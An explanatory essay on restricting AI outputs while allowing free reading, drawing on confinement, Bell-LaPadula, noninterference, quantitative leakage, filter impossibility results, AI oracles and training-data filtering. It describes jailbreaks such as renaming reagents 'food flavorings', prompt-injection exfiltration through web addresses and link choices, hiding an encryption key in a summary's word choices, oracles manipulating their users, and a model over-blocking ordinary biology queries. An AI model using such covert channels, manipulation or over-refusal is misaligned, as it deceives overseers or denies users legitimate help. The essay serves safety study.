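# Restricting what an AI model outputs while letting it read anything

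## Reading, output limits and the case for guarding only what a model says

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, and many then connect it to search engines, mailboxes and company files. Their safety measures can restrict its intake, which is everything it reads, or its output, which is everything it writes or does. Many current systems let the model read almost anything and rely on trained refusals, filters and approval prompts to limit its output. Whether that keeps people safe depends on how reading affects a model and on whether every harm has to pass through one of these checks.

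A hypothetical company gives its staff an assistant that may open any web page and any file on the company's servers, but may return only a one-paragraph summary to the employee who asked. That output is about as narrow as it can be while the assistant remains useful.

### How text gets into a model

Text reaches a model through training, its context or stored memory. Surveys such as *AI Meets Brain* (2025) use the same division.

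A model stores what it learns in training in its weights, the billions of numbers from which it computes its next word. That knowledge lasts as long as the model does, and only someone who holds the weights can try to remove it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains why such attempts tend to disappoint. A developer can delete a document from a training set, but after training the weights contain no separate record of it to delete. The sure remedy is to train a new model without the document, which is often prohibitively expensive and still guarantees little about the output. A retrained model can still produce a deleted phone number, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Even retraining is no remedy once the weights are published. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International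 AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can roll back every copy of a model once the public can download it.

The context is the text in front of the model while it answers: the question, the operator's instructions, and any pages or files the system has fetched. Fetching documents into the context before answering is called retrieval. The context doesn't change the model's weights, and it stops influencing the model when the conversation ends. Context windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) in early GPT models to more than 200,000, but *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a longer window still provides no storage between sessions and no controls over deletion or access. The provider usually keeps the transcript after the conversation ends. If a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI also removes the connected-app data retained in it. Disconnecting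 the app does not remove that data from past conversations.

Stored memory is text that the system saves outside the weights and loads back into the context on later occasions. It lasts until someone deletes it, which the user can do with some effort. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, uploaded files and connected accounts such as Gmail among the sources. Deleting a chat may not delete a memory made from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Even so, stored memory is far easier to govern than weights. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rates external stores strongest on tracing an item's origin, on permissions and on records of deletion, and rates memory inside the model weakest on auditing and deletion.

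One route can also lead to another. OpenAI may use chats and remembered details from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user opts out, though by default it does not train on business accounts. So a contract that the summary assistant opens on Monday might be gone from its context by Tuesday, stay in stored memory until an employee deletes it, or, if the operator trains on its logs, end up in weights from which nobody can cleanly remove it.

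### How developers limit what comes out

Refusal training rewards a model for complying with acceptable requests and declining the rest. It copes badly with dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and seriously harmful uses. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the exact electrical set-up to ignite a firework charge from a distance. The user may be planning a display or building a bomb. An older model, o3, treated the request as innocent and supplied the figures. GPT-5, trained with a newer method, withheld them, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template without numbers. The newer method penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards safe answers for helpfulness, so the content of the answer matters more than the user's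 apparent purpose. OpenAI presents this as a cure for the brittleness of refusals when users hide their intent. It found that its model became safer and more helpful, and that its remaining mistakes were milder.

A filter is a separate program that checks the model's answers, and often the requests too. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two generations of them. The first cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more computing. Attackers then found they could tell the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless by itself. Anthropic replaced the separate checks on requests and answers with a single classifier that reads both together, and successful attacks in human testing fell by more than half. The current version starts with a check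 on the model's internal activity that takes little computing, and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic. These good results come from a system that checks the request and the model's internal activity as well as what the model says.

Answer formats restrict output more bluntly. Bogen and colleagues contrast generative models with older classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels. A program that can return only "cat" or "dog" may be wrong, but it cannot output a recipe. The assistant's one-paragraph limit falls between the two, since it rules out a forty-page manual but leaves room for almost any single fact.

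Blocked actions matter for agents, which are models that use tools and take several steps on their own to finish a task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, comes close to combining free reading with guarded output. By default, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the agent can read and search files without asking but needs a person's approval to edit a file or run most commands. The surrounding software enforces these rules, so an instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the software allows. Reading is still partly restricted, because the agent needs read permission to open files outside its working directory.

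### Three harms and their exits

Any dangerous help a person gets from a model must be in something the person receives, such as an explanation, a piece of code or a design. With the summary assistant, that can only be the paragraph.

The AI itself may act harmfully, for example by deleting records or attacking another computer. The harm then comes through an action, such as a command, an edit, a payment or a message. The summary assistant can take almost no actions, which is much of its appeal, although a slanted paragraph could still lead a manager to do the damage.

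Private information can leak to somebody who has no right to it, and this harm can happen by more routes than the others. The model's answer may reveal the information. A route that is easier to overlook is opening a live web page, which sends a request to somebody else's server, and the address in that request can carry data. For this reason ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI offers to people with sensitive data, restricts browsing to saved copies of pages, so that no live request leaves the company's own network (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). Search queries raise a similar but smaller problem, since ChatGPT may draw on remembered details, such as a user's location or diet, when it words them.

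Any of these harms can begin with a prompt injection, which is text in something a model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. A web page might contain a line telling the assistant to look up the company's passwords and include them in the next web address it visits. Lockdown Mode is meant to block the last step, in which the data leaves. It does not keep the injected line out of what the model reads, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* states that an injection in a saved page or an uploaded file can still change the behaviour or accuracy of a response.

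### What would make the policy coherent

Letting a model read anything and guarding only its outputs is a coherent policy against a given harm if what the model reads can lead to that harm only through a guarded output, and if the guard can recognise the harm there. A system may meet both conditions for one harm but not for another.

The summary assistant shows how each condition can fail. If it opens live pages, a leak can occur before it writes its summary, so a filter on the summary cannot catch it and coverage is incomplete. Suppose instead that the company restricts it to saved pages, and an employee who asks about staffing costs gets a summary that mentions a colleague's salary. The harm now passes through the guarded output, but a filter that reads only the summary cannot determine whether this employee may see the figure. It would also need the employee's identity and the file the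 number came from.

Coverage also requires the developer or operator to run the model. Bogen and colleagues note that filters are part of the system around a model, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them. No filter recognizes every harmful output, and the tolerable number of misses depends on the harm. A company might accept an occasional leaked salary, but nobody would accept the same error rate for working instructions to start an epidemic.

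### The case for letting a model read freely

Much hazardous text is already public, and a user can open the same web pages that the model opens. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks accounts for this by measuring what an attacker gains beyond existing tools. If the attacker gains nothing, the jailbreak counts as informational. A model would have scored high for finding the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, but scores zero for finding it today because every scanner detects it. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because someone can have access to a text without being able to use it. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and needs a model only to explain the steps he cannot follow. Knowing that the recipe is public does not tell us how much that explanation adds.

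A stronger argument is that some people need dangerous knowledge for good work. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples and also describes a guard that was too broad. At launch, Claude Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries, including ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results, and they were sent to a less capable model. The overlap is just as close in computer security, because defenders scan their own code for flaws, which is also an attacker's first step. Inside Privacy, summarising the International AI Safety Report 2026, notes that restrictions on harmful cyber use can slow defensive work.

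An advantage of guarding a model's output is that developers can adjust the guard later. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind its biology classifier and retraining it, which cut the number of diverted queries by about 85%. The model already had the relevant knowledge. Developers can also set different guards for different users. Anthropic supplies Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. If the company had removed the knowledge from the model's weights, it could not have served these users by changing a filter.

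An output filter also needs some knowledge of what it blocks. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter against pictures of Spiderman must be able to recognize Spiderman, probably because its makers trained it on pictures of him. A developer may therefore remove a subject from the main model and still keep knowledge of it elsewhere in the system. This supports letting some part of the system read hazardous material, but it does not show that the main model must, because a small classifier that returns only "allow" or "block" could do the reading.

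Restricting what a model reads has no natural stopping point. Bogen and colleagues point out that one can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from an ordinary high-school chemistry course, and few people would want a model that doesn't know high-school chemistry. Filtering the training data also doesn't fully solve the problem, since models trained on filtered data can still use dangerous text that someone places in their context, as O'Brien and colleagues found.

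### Where the case might fail

Recognition looks like the weaker of the two conditions. Some harm is not visible in the output because it depends on what the reader already has. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that supplies one missing detail about a single chemical reaction, innocuous alone, to a user who has everything else. Developers often hope to avoid such harm by keeping answers general. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a study of how models handle dual-use requests, distinguishes outright refusals, high-level answers on the requested topic, concrete answers to a safer version of the task, and direct answers. The direct answers were often unsafe, but the study concludes that keeping an answer high-level is not a reliable way to make it safe either. This bears directly on the summary assistant, whose only safeguard is that it summarises.

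A model can also hide things in an answer that looks clean. The "food flavorings" trick was crude, and a human reader who had seen the request could recognize it. It is partly a mathematical question whether a guard could catch a subtler code, or whether some limit on length or format would make catching it unnecessary.

The case for free reading also depends on the assumption that reading gives a model information without otherwise changing it. Prompt injection is already an exception. Text in the training data might have a slower effect, changing how the model behaves in situations unrelated to the text's subject, and stored memory could carry a planted instruction from one task to the next. The guard would then be checking the output of a model whose behavior had changed, perhaps in ways the guard's designers never thought to look for.

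Finally, nobody can tell from a model's answers alone how much they help someone in a laboratory. If instructions without practical training give people little ability, an imperfect guard may be good enough. If a model's patient explanation of public text gives readers skill they could not have gained alone, the guard has to be far better, and the argument that the text was already public is much weaker.

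## Theory: can limits on answers make a system safe if it reads everything?

Computer security researchers faced a version of this problem in the early 1970s, with programs that had no aims of their own. A company might rent a tax program from an outside supplier and have to let it read confidential accounts. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asked how such a customer could stop the program from passing the data to anyone else, above all the supplier. A leak usually leaves the customer no evidence, unlike a bad calculation, which produces wrong results.

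### What confinement requires

Some of the routes on Lampson's list are obvious. The program can save the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file the owner can open, or send a message. Others are less obvious. For example, the owner has to receive a bill, and the amount can encode data. Restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes/no question, but eliminating it takes more drastic measures. AI services that charge by the token have the same problem, because a model can change the bill by writing more or less than it needs to.

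A program can also leak information by varying how hard it works the computer, since a second program on the same machine can detect the pattern from the slowdown. Lampson called this a covert channel, a route out of a system that was not meant to carry information. The channel may be slow and noisy, but a suitable code will still transmit the message reliably as long as the first program has any effect on the machine's performance.

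Lampson's first remedy is that a confined program must not keep any information from one call to the next. If it also calls no other program, it cannot leak, but hardly any useful program can work that way. A more practical rule is that the customer decides in advance everything an outsider will be able to observe. For example, the customer works out the bill from a published price list. The operating system forces the program's visible behaviour to match the customer's specification, slowing the program down if necessary. Where that is too burdensome, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

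The summary assistant from the previous section would have to retain nothing from one employee when it served the next, and take the same time to produce every answer. Stored memory violates the first requirement. Even perfect confinement would protect the company only against outsiders. Lampson's customer is entitled to the program's answer, so confinement does not prevent an answer that harms the customer, or one that this particular employee should not have seen.

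### Rules that tie writing to reading

Armed forces had the second problem because their computers held files at several levels of secrecy and served people with different clearances. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) modelled such a computer mathematically, and Landwehr's 1981 survey of security models sets out the two rules that came from it. A program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's. It may write only to places whose level is at least as high as the level of the material it uses. People usually call these rules "no read up" and "no write down".

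The second rule is meant to stop a program that secretly copies a classified file into an unclassified one when a cleared officer runs it in good faith. The officer is allowed to read the file, so a rule about reading alone would not stop the copy.

Under these rules, a program with the highest clearance may read everything, provided it writes only for readers who also have the highest clearance. The limit on output depends on what the program has read, not on the text of the output. If the summary assistant has opened the payroll file, its summary counts as payroll information even when it is about the canteen menu.

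Applied strictly, this rule makes a shared assistant close to useless. Landwehr describes a database project in which Hinke and Schaefer considered a similar rule for access lists, where only people with access to every file a program had read could open the file it wrote. They advised against it because the only person left on the list would often be the one who had run the program. ADEPT-50, a working system of the period, similarly raised the classification of new files as a session went on and never lowered it. Landwehr points out that this leads to routine overclassification, that staff then routinely downgrade files, and that this makes a deliberate leak harder to spot.

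Bell and LaPadula allowed for "trusted subjects", programs exempt from the rule on writing because somebody relies on them not to leak. Landwehr complains that their model gives little guidance on which programs deserve the exemption. A company that lets a language model read every file and then answer ordinary employees has in effect granted it this exemption. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why a language model is a poor candidate. Engineers traditionally build the trusted part of a system from components that behave predictably and whose properties they can sometimes prove, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. Even if it refuses improper requests 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the cases where it doesn't.

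The Bell-LaPadula rules protect secrets, but they don't stop an untrustworthy program from corrupting important files. In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba worked out a second set of rules to prevent this. His levels measure trustworthiness rather than secrecy, and the rules for reading and writing are reversed. Under the strict version, a program may read only from sources at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to places no more trustworthy than itself. For example, an agent with authority over the payroll could not read an anonymous web page.

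Biba also described less strict versions. In one, a program may read anything, but its level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, and from then on it can change only things at or below that level. An agent that had opened the anonymous page could still draft a memo but could no longer alter the payroll. This is probably the most coherent way in the early theory to combine free reading with guarded actions, but it is inconvenient, because one untrustworthy page can block an agent from higher-level changes for the rest of the job. A looser version fixes the program's level permanently, lets it read anything and restricts only what it may change. The program then has to check for itself whether what it reads is sound. This is a serious weakness for a language model, because prompt injection works by defeating that check.

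A program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can damage data without reading anything, according to a lecture from Purdue University's *Access Control* course. A read restriction can therefore completely prevent the leak of a particular file, but it can remove only some causes of harmful action, such as a planted instruction. Builders of AI agents have begun to apply both sets of rules. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, found that turning them on cut their agent's success on ordinary tasks from 53% to 29%.

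### Seeing without being seen

Lampson could list leaks but could not prove that the list was complete. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, avoided the need for a list by defining security through what each user can see. Take any sequence of commands that the users of a system might give, and note what Alice sees at the end. Now delete every command that came from Bob and run the sequence again. If Alice sees exactly the same thing, whatever sequence one starts from, then Bob does not interfere with Alice. In symbols, where w is a sequence of commands and p(w) is the same sequence without Bob's,

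out(w, Alice) = out(p(w), Alice) for every w.

This property is called noninterference. It covers every route from Bob to Alice, provided "what Alice sees" includes everything she can observe. Goguen and Meseguer assume that it does, so the definition covers response times and bills only if whoever applies it includes them in the model.

They call a group of users invisible if the group interferes with nobody outside it, because its members can see without being seen. Free reading is safest when the reader is invisible, since it can read every file without affecting anyone outside the group, but this also makes it useless to them. We can test the summary assistant by changing one colleague's salary in the payroll file, leaving everything else alone, and asking for the same summary. If any word can come out differently, the payroll file interferes with the employee who reads the summary.

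A useful assistant therefore needs exceptions. Goguen and Meseguer's framework can express them as policies that let one group affect another only through a named set of commands. For example, the company might let payroll data reach department heads only through a command that returns the total wage bill. Goguen and Meseguer state at the start that the framework does not cover what a person can work out by combining information he or she is allowed to have, which they call the aggregation problem. A department head who gets the total before and after somebody leaves can subtract one from the other to work out that person's wage.

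### How much an answer can carry

Some systems have to reveal something about a secret to work. A password checker that rejects a guess reveals that the guess is not the password, and an election has to publish its totals. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), therefore looked for a way to measure leaks so that small ones could be tolerated. The measure is an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try.

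Before seeing any output, the best an attacker can do is to name the likeliest secret. Call the probability of that secret V. After seeing the output, the attacker names whichever secret is likeliest given that output, and Smith shows that the average chance of success is

V(after) = the sum, over every possible output, of the largest value of P(output | secret) × P(secret).

If the system has N distinguishable outputs, this sum has N terms. None of them can exceed V, because a conditional probability is never more than 1. So the chance of a correct guess can grow at most N-fold. Measured in bits, which count doublings, the leak is at most log₂ N. Smith proves that the leak is exactly log₂ N when a program involves no randomness and all secrets are equally likely. The upper limit needs neither condition, so it also applies to language models, which usually pick their words partly at random.

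This limit is for a single answer, and the limits for several answers add up. Two answers with N possibilities each have N² possible combinations, so together they can carry at most 2 × log₂ N bits. Here are the limits for some familiar kinds of output.

| Output | Possible outputs | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 2 | 1 bit |
| One choice from a list of 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 bits |
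| 128 yes/no answers | 2¹²⁸ | 128 bits |
| A 500-token summary, 100,000-token vocabulary | 100,000⁵⁰⁰ | about 8,300 bits |

A common kind of encryption key is 128 bits long. Guessing one is hopeless, and a single yes/no answer barely helps, since it can at most double the 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success. But an attacker who can ask 128 yes/no questions can ask about each bit in turn and learn the whole key. How much leaks depends on what the questions are as well as how many are asked. Smith contrasts this kind of search with guessing a password, where each wrong guess eliminates only one candidate. After 128 wrong guesses, an attacker knows almost nothing about a 128-bit key, even though the maximum possible leak is the same in both cases.

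The summary can hold much more information than its length suggests. Each token is a choice among 100,000, which is worth about 16.6 bits, so 500 tokens can hold about 8,300 bits, or roughly one kilobyte. That is enough for 64 keys of 128 bits each. A summary that has to make sense carries far less than this maximum, but it can still carry a key without looking odd. Suppose that at 128 points in the text, two wordings would work equally well, such as "large" and "big". A writer who chooses between them according to the bits of the key can hide the whole key in a summary whose sentences are all true and on topic, and only a reader who knows the code will notice.

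The ceiling also has to count everything an observer can distinguish. A refusal is a third possible answer to a yes/no question. If a yes/no answer can arrive after any of eight distinguishable delays, the delay can carry three bits in addition to the answer's one, for a total of four.

Relaxing the ceiling and controlling the average leak instead could be risky. Smith's main argument is that the usual average, based on Shannon's measure of information, can be badly misleading. Adapted to a 128-bit key, Smith's example compares two programs. The first reveals the entire key one time in eight and otherwise reveals almost nothing. The second always reveals the last 17 bits. On Shannon's measure, the first leaks about 16.2 bits and the second 17, so the second looks slightly worse. But an attacker who sees the first program's output has at least one chance in eight of knowing the key, while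 an attacker who sees the second's must still guess 111 bits. An assistant that very occasionally prints a whole confidential file resembles the first program, and its average leak could be low despite that danger.

A severe limit on output therefore guarantees protection for long keys and large archives, even if the model is hostile and has read everything. It does not protect short secrets. A salary of up to a million, given to the nearest thousand, takes only ten bits, and whether a colleague is pregnant takes one, so any readable summary is large enough to leak them.

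### Opening a page sends something out

All this assumes that the designer has counted every output, and an assistant that browses has outputs besides its answers. Lampson's list includes a leak that requires only reading. On some computers, nobody can open a file for writing while another program is reading it. A confined program can open and close such a file in a pattern, while an accomplice outside keeps trying to write to it and notes when the attempt fails. Each failure or success is a signal, so the program can send a steady stream of data without writing anything.

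Web access makes it much easier for a model to leak data. If a model can request live pages, 100 freely chosen characters in an address, from an alphabet of 64, can carry 600 bits, which is more than four encryption keys. A model that is forbidden to compose addresses can still leak data by choosing which links to follow. If an attacker's page has 1,024 links, each click conveys ten bits, and 13 clicks are enough for a key. A ten-word search query, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, could carry about 133 bits. The query is less dangerous because it goes to the search company and not directly to an attacker, but it still carries the same number of bits.

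So an assistant that looks at fifty live pages before returning a single yes or no outputs more than one bit. Christodorescu and colleagues collected 11 case studies of attacks on real agents, which show that data theft of this general kind is no longer only a theoretical worry.

Lampson's solution to the file trick was to let the confined program keep reading from a private copy, so that the writer cannot tell that anyone is reading. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode applies the same principle with saved pages. Saved pages work only if the choice of which pages to save does not depend on the secret. If the system fetches a missing page because the assistant requested it, the request still reaches the outside world, only slightly later.

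### Why a small answer can do great harm

The number of bits in an answer measures how much it can reveal about a secret, but not how much harm can follow when people act on it. If the operators of a chemical plant ask an AI whether they can safely restart a damaged reactor, the answer "yes" carries one bit, but the plant may explode if that answer is wrong. Limiting the AI to one word instead of a long report doesn't make the decision any less dangerous, and it removes the reasoning that might have shown the operators the mistake.

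A very short answer can also give a person dangerous help. Ten bits are too few to hold a set of instructions, but they are exactly enough to identify the one working design among 1,024 candidates. Someone who already has those candidates would otherwise face hundreds of trials. A limit on length stops neither this person nor Bogen and colleagues' user who lacks a single detail.

The leakage limit therefore gives good protection against one of the three harms, the escape of private information, when the secret is long and the total output is tiny. It offers very little protection against the other two. To limit those harms at the output, designers need a way to judge what the answer means.

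### Can a filter judge what an answer means?

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish filters that judge meaning from filters that look for a fixed pattern, such as a list of banned words. They offer two arguments that the first kind cannot be perfect.

The first result concerns answers that contain computer programs. By Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has some given property, unless the property is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do. "Does something harmful" is not trivial, so no filter can sort all programs correctly into harmful and harmless. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. The theorem also allows a cautious filter that passes only programs it can verify and blocks the rest. Such a filter can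 be safe, but it will also block many harmless programs.

Their second argument does apply to answers of limited length. If an answer is forbidden, the same answer in cipher should be forbidden too, at least when the user can decipher it. But if a filter permits some answers and forbids others, there is always a cipher that turns a forbidden answer into a permitted one. The filter has no way to determine which ciphers the user knows, so any permitted answer might be a forbidden one in disguise. Unless the filter blocks every answer, it could in principle let any forbidden answer through in cipher.

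The proof is short and relies on a strict standard, under which a filter fails if an answer could be forbidden content disguised by some cipher, however far-fetched. The disguise is useful only if the model can apply the cipher accurately. In 2023 models often could not, although Glukhov and colleagues expected tools for running code to change this. The proof also covers only filters that check the answer alone. A filter that checks the request too may have access to the user's explanation of the cipher. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their strict result does not cover such filters, or methods that examine a model's internal activity, though they doubt that either can offer guarantees. Anthropic's classifiers now use both, and their low failure rate in testing is compatible with the theorem, because proving that no filter is perfect doesn't establish how often a good one fails.

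A disguised message still has to fit into the answer, so limiting the answer's length limits how much the message can leak. If the system may say only "yes" or "no", a user can get at most one bit of a forbidden text at a time. Glukhov and colleagues describe how a patient user could still collect a whole text by asking for each bit in a separate conversation. They conclude that output filtering alone prevents all leaks only if it permits a single answer. The leakage limit gives the same result, since log₂ 1 is zero.

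### Harmless parts

Even a filter that classified every answer correctly could fail, because a user can combine harmless answers to do harm. Glukhov and colleagues point to an Isaac Asimov story in which robots may not harm people, yet several of them together poison a man because each performs one innocent step without knowing about the others. A user can do the same with a model by dividing a forbidden task into permitted parts and asking for each in a new conversation. The filter checks each part separately and correctly allows it.

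This requires a user who knows how the parts fit together, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it can require a lot of knowledge. In the extreme case, a model that will print any letter of the alphabet has supplied all the parts of every forbidden text, but only a person who already knows the text could put them in order. The interesting cases are less extreme, where a user knows the general plan and lacks some components, or can get the plan from the model as well. Glukhov and colleagues advise assessing this danger case by case.

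*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), a later paper from Glukhov's group, argues that evaluators should ask how far a model's answers help somebody infer dangerous information, rather than whether any single answer is dangerous. It warns that making a model more resistant to trick prompts "provides a false sense of safety", because pieces of knowledge depend on one another and most have good uses as well as bad ones. A defence that withheld every piece that might contribute to harm would also fail many honest users, so the paper expects any proper defence to make the model somewhat less useful.

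This is a harder version of the aggregation problem that Goguen and Meseguer set aside in 1982. An army can at least list its secrets and record who has seen what. The operator of a public chatbot would need to track each person across conversations and accounts, and still couldn't know what that person had read elsewhere. In their earlier paper, Glukhov and colleagues recommend using ordinary security measures, such as access controls and user monitoring, rather than treating the problem as one of building a better filter.

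They also identify an exception. A system that can return only answers from a short list that people have approved beforehand cannot give an unexpected answer, but the model then becomes something like a large lookup table. To rule out harm from combinations, someone would also have to check every possible combination of questions and answers, which may take an unreasonable amount of work.

### Machines that only answer questions

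Everything so far treats the model as a passive source or as a human attacker's tool. Philosophers and AI researchers have also asked what happens if the system has its own aims and is cleverer than the people who guard it. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Nobody knew how to ensure that such a system's aims were good, so they looked at ways to control it even if its aims were flawed. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI free to act, but would still be potentially dangerous.

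The main difficulty is that the person who reads the answers can act on them. In Lampson's problem, the customer wants the data kept secure, and the danger is an outside accomplice who wants to obtain it. An oracle with aims of its own would try to make the customer its accomplice. It would not need a covert channel, because its answers go directly to the customer. Everything it had read about human psychology, or about that person, would help it choose its words.

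Armstrong and O'Rorke later proposed two designs in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Both change the oracle's incentives, and both are intended to be safe even if the oracle would manipulate its users given the chance. In the first, the counterfactual oracle, the system hides randomly selected answers from everyone and later scores them automatically against what actually happened. The oracle is rewarded only for these hidden answers, so it has an incentive to answer as if nobody will read what it writes, and manipulation brings no reward. The second, the low-bandwidth oracle, must choose its answer from a list that its users have drawn up. A list of 1,024 answers limits it to ten bits per answer, which is too little to compose a persuasive speech.

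The low-bandwidth design closely resembles the pre-approved list of Glukhov and colleagues. Its safety depends heavily on the people who write the list, because the oracle can recommend a disastrous plan if the list contains one. The low-bandwidth and counterfactual designs also both assume that the system aims only to maximize its reward for the current question. An oracle with longer-term goals could accept a low score on one question to influence its users later, or could spread a message over many answers. The counterfactual design also has narrower uses, because it only works for questions whose answers a machine can later check.

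### Keeping knowledge out

If a clever system is dangerous partly because of what it knows about us, one could limit what it reads. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers suggested first creating advanced AI inside a simulated world, where people could study it before deciding whether to let it out. He argued that this world must not let information out freely or let in information about us, because a system that understood its observers could manipulate them. He also recognized that a simulated world nobody could observe would be pointless, and that as soon as people observe it, it can affect them.

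This proposal assumes the least about the system's aims. Because they might be anything, the designers rely on keeping the system ignorant of people. It is too late to do this with current language models, because developers train them on a large part of what people have written about themselves.

A milder version appears in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay in which Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for more research on AI that learns as little as possible about people. Their best argument is that people can check such an AI's work more reliably. Suppose an AI designs a bridge without knowing how human inspectors think. If the inspectors find the design sound, their approval is independent evidence, because the AI could not have aimed for it. If the AI has a good model of the inspectors, their approval is much weaker evidence, because the AI might have produced a design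 that only looks sound to them. Kumar and Garrabrant also expected that a system ignorant of people would be less able to manipulate them if its aims turned out to be bad.

The proposal to keep an AI system ignorant of people has drawbacks, which its proponents acknowledged. Much of what people want from AI, from medical advice to a tactful letter, requires knowledge of people, and a system that knows nothing about us may misunderstand our requests. Keeping it ignorant is also difficult, since it can infer a good deal about human beings from the things they build and the data they collect. The proposal suits engineering or mathematics better than an office assistant. It is relevant to models that can read anything because people who check a model's output rely on their own judgment, and a model that has read widely about human judgment could learn to satisfy them without being safe.

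### Understanding without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world as broadly as possible. The paper divides the power to act into intelligence, goals, and means of affecting the world. The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could affect the world only by answering questions with probabilities. One part of the system would form theories that explain its observations. Another would use those theories to answer questions, and would report its uncertainty where several theories fit the evidence. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop the approach.

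An ordinary language model learns to continue text, which includes continuing lies and following orders. A Scientist AI would instead treat a statement on a web page as an observation that somebody wrote it, then estimate how likely the statement is to be true. It would treat a planted instruction as a fact about what is written on the page. If that worked, the system could learn from anything it read without following the instructions in it.

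Whether limiting answers can make a system safe depends mainly on whether training can produce a very capable system with no goals. Bengio and colleagues want to achieve this by rewarding the system for accurate probabilities and never for the effects of its answers. A sceptic can reply that systems sometimes learn things their designers did not intend, and that a powerful predictor might acquire something like a goal during training. Theory alone does not settle whether this would happen.

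A second objection is that the predictor's users have goals even if the predictor has none. A user can ask which action is most likely to bring about some result, take that action, and ask again. Automating this loop turns the predictor into an agent that pursues the user's goal. Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would push developers in this direction, because systems that act are more useful than systems that only advise. A perfectly honest Scientist AI would also be more useful to someone seeking dangerous help than a chatbot that makes mistakes, so the Scientist AI would need a guard on its answers like any other model. The guard would also have to cover private information, which a system without goals might reveal simply because someone asked.

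Predictions can also affect whether they come true. If a trusted AI announces that a bank will probably fail, the bank's customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, even if the AI had no goal of causing it. Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle avoids this by predicting what would happen if nobody heard the prediction, though people who do hear it have to remember that it assumes nobody did.

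Bengio and colleagues also propose using a Scientist AI as a guard for other systems. It would read an agent's proposed action, estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and block it if the probability is above a set limit. Wide reading and narrow output fit together unusually well here, because the guard needs broad knowledge to recognise a dangerous plan but outputs only a number, which a fixed rule compares with the limit. This gives it little opportunity to leak secrets or persuade anyone. But restricting the output to a number doesn't ensure that the number is right, and if the guard rates a catastrophic action as safe, the agent goes ahead.

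## Experiments that take dangerous knowledge out of the model

Chalmers, Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep an AI system ignorant of people in general. Most experimenters have had a narrower goal: to make a language model ignorant of one dangerous subject and leave it otherwise normal. Success would fix two weaknesses of guarding only the output. Trick prompts could not extract a fact the model never learned, and the model would stay ignorant even if somebody downloaded its weights and ran it without the filters.

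Data filtering removes chosen documents before training starts, so it restricts what the model reads. Unlearning instead changes a finished model so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge. It is meant to imitate the effect of filtering without training a new model.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch that differed mainly in whether they had seen text related to biological threats. The text they removed was published science on topics near the dangerous ones. It is fairly harmless, but it stands in for the knowledge a developer would want to remove.

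The filter has up to two stages. In the first, a simple program searched every training document for key terms such as "pathogen", which a language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on dual-use biology. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. Many harmless biology documents also mention pathogens, so the second stage passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to distinguish threat-related text from ordinary science. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

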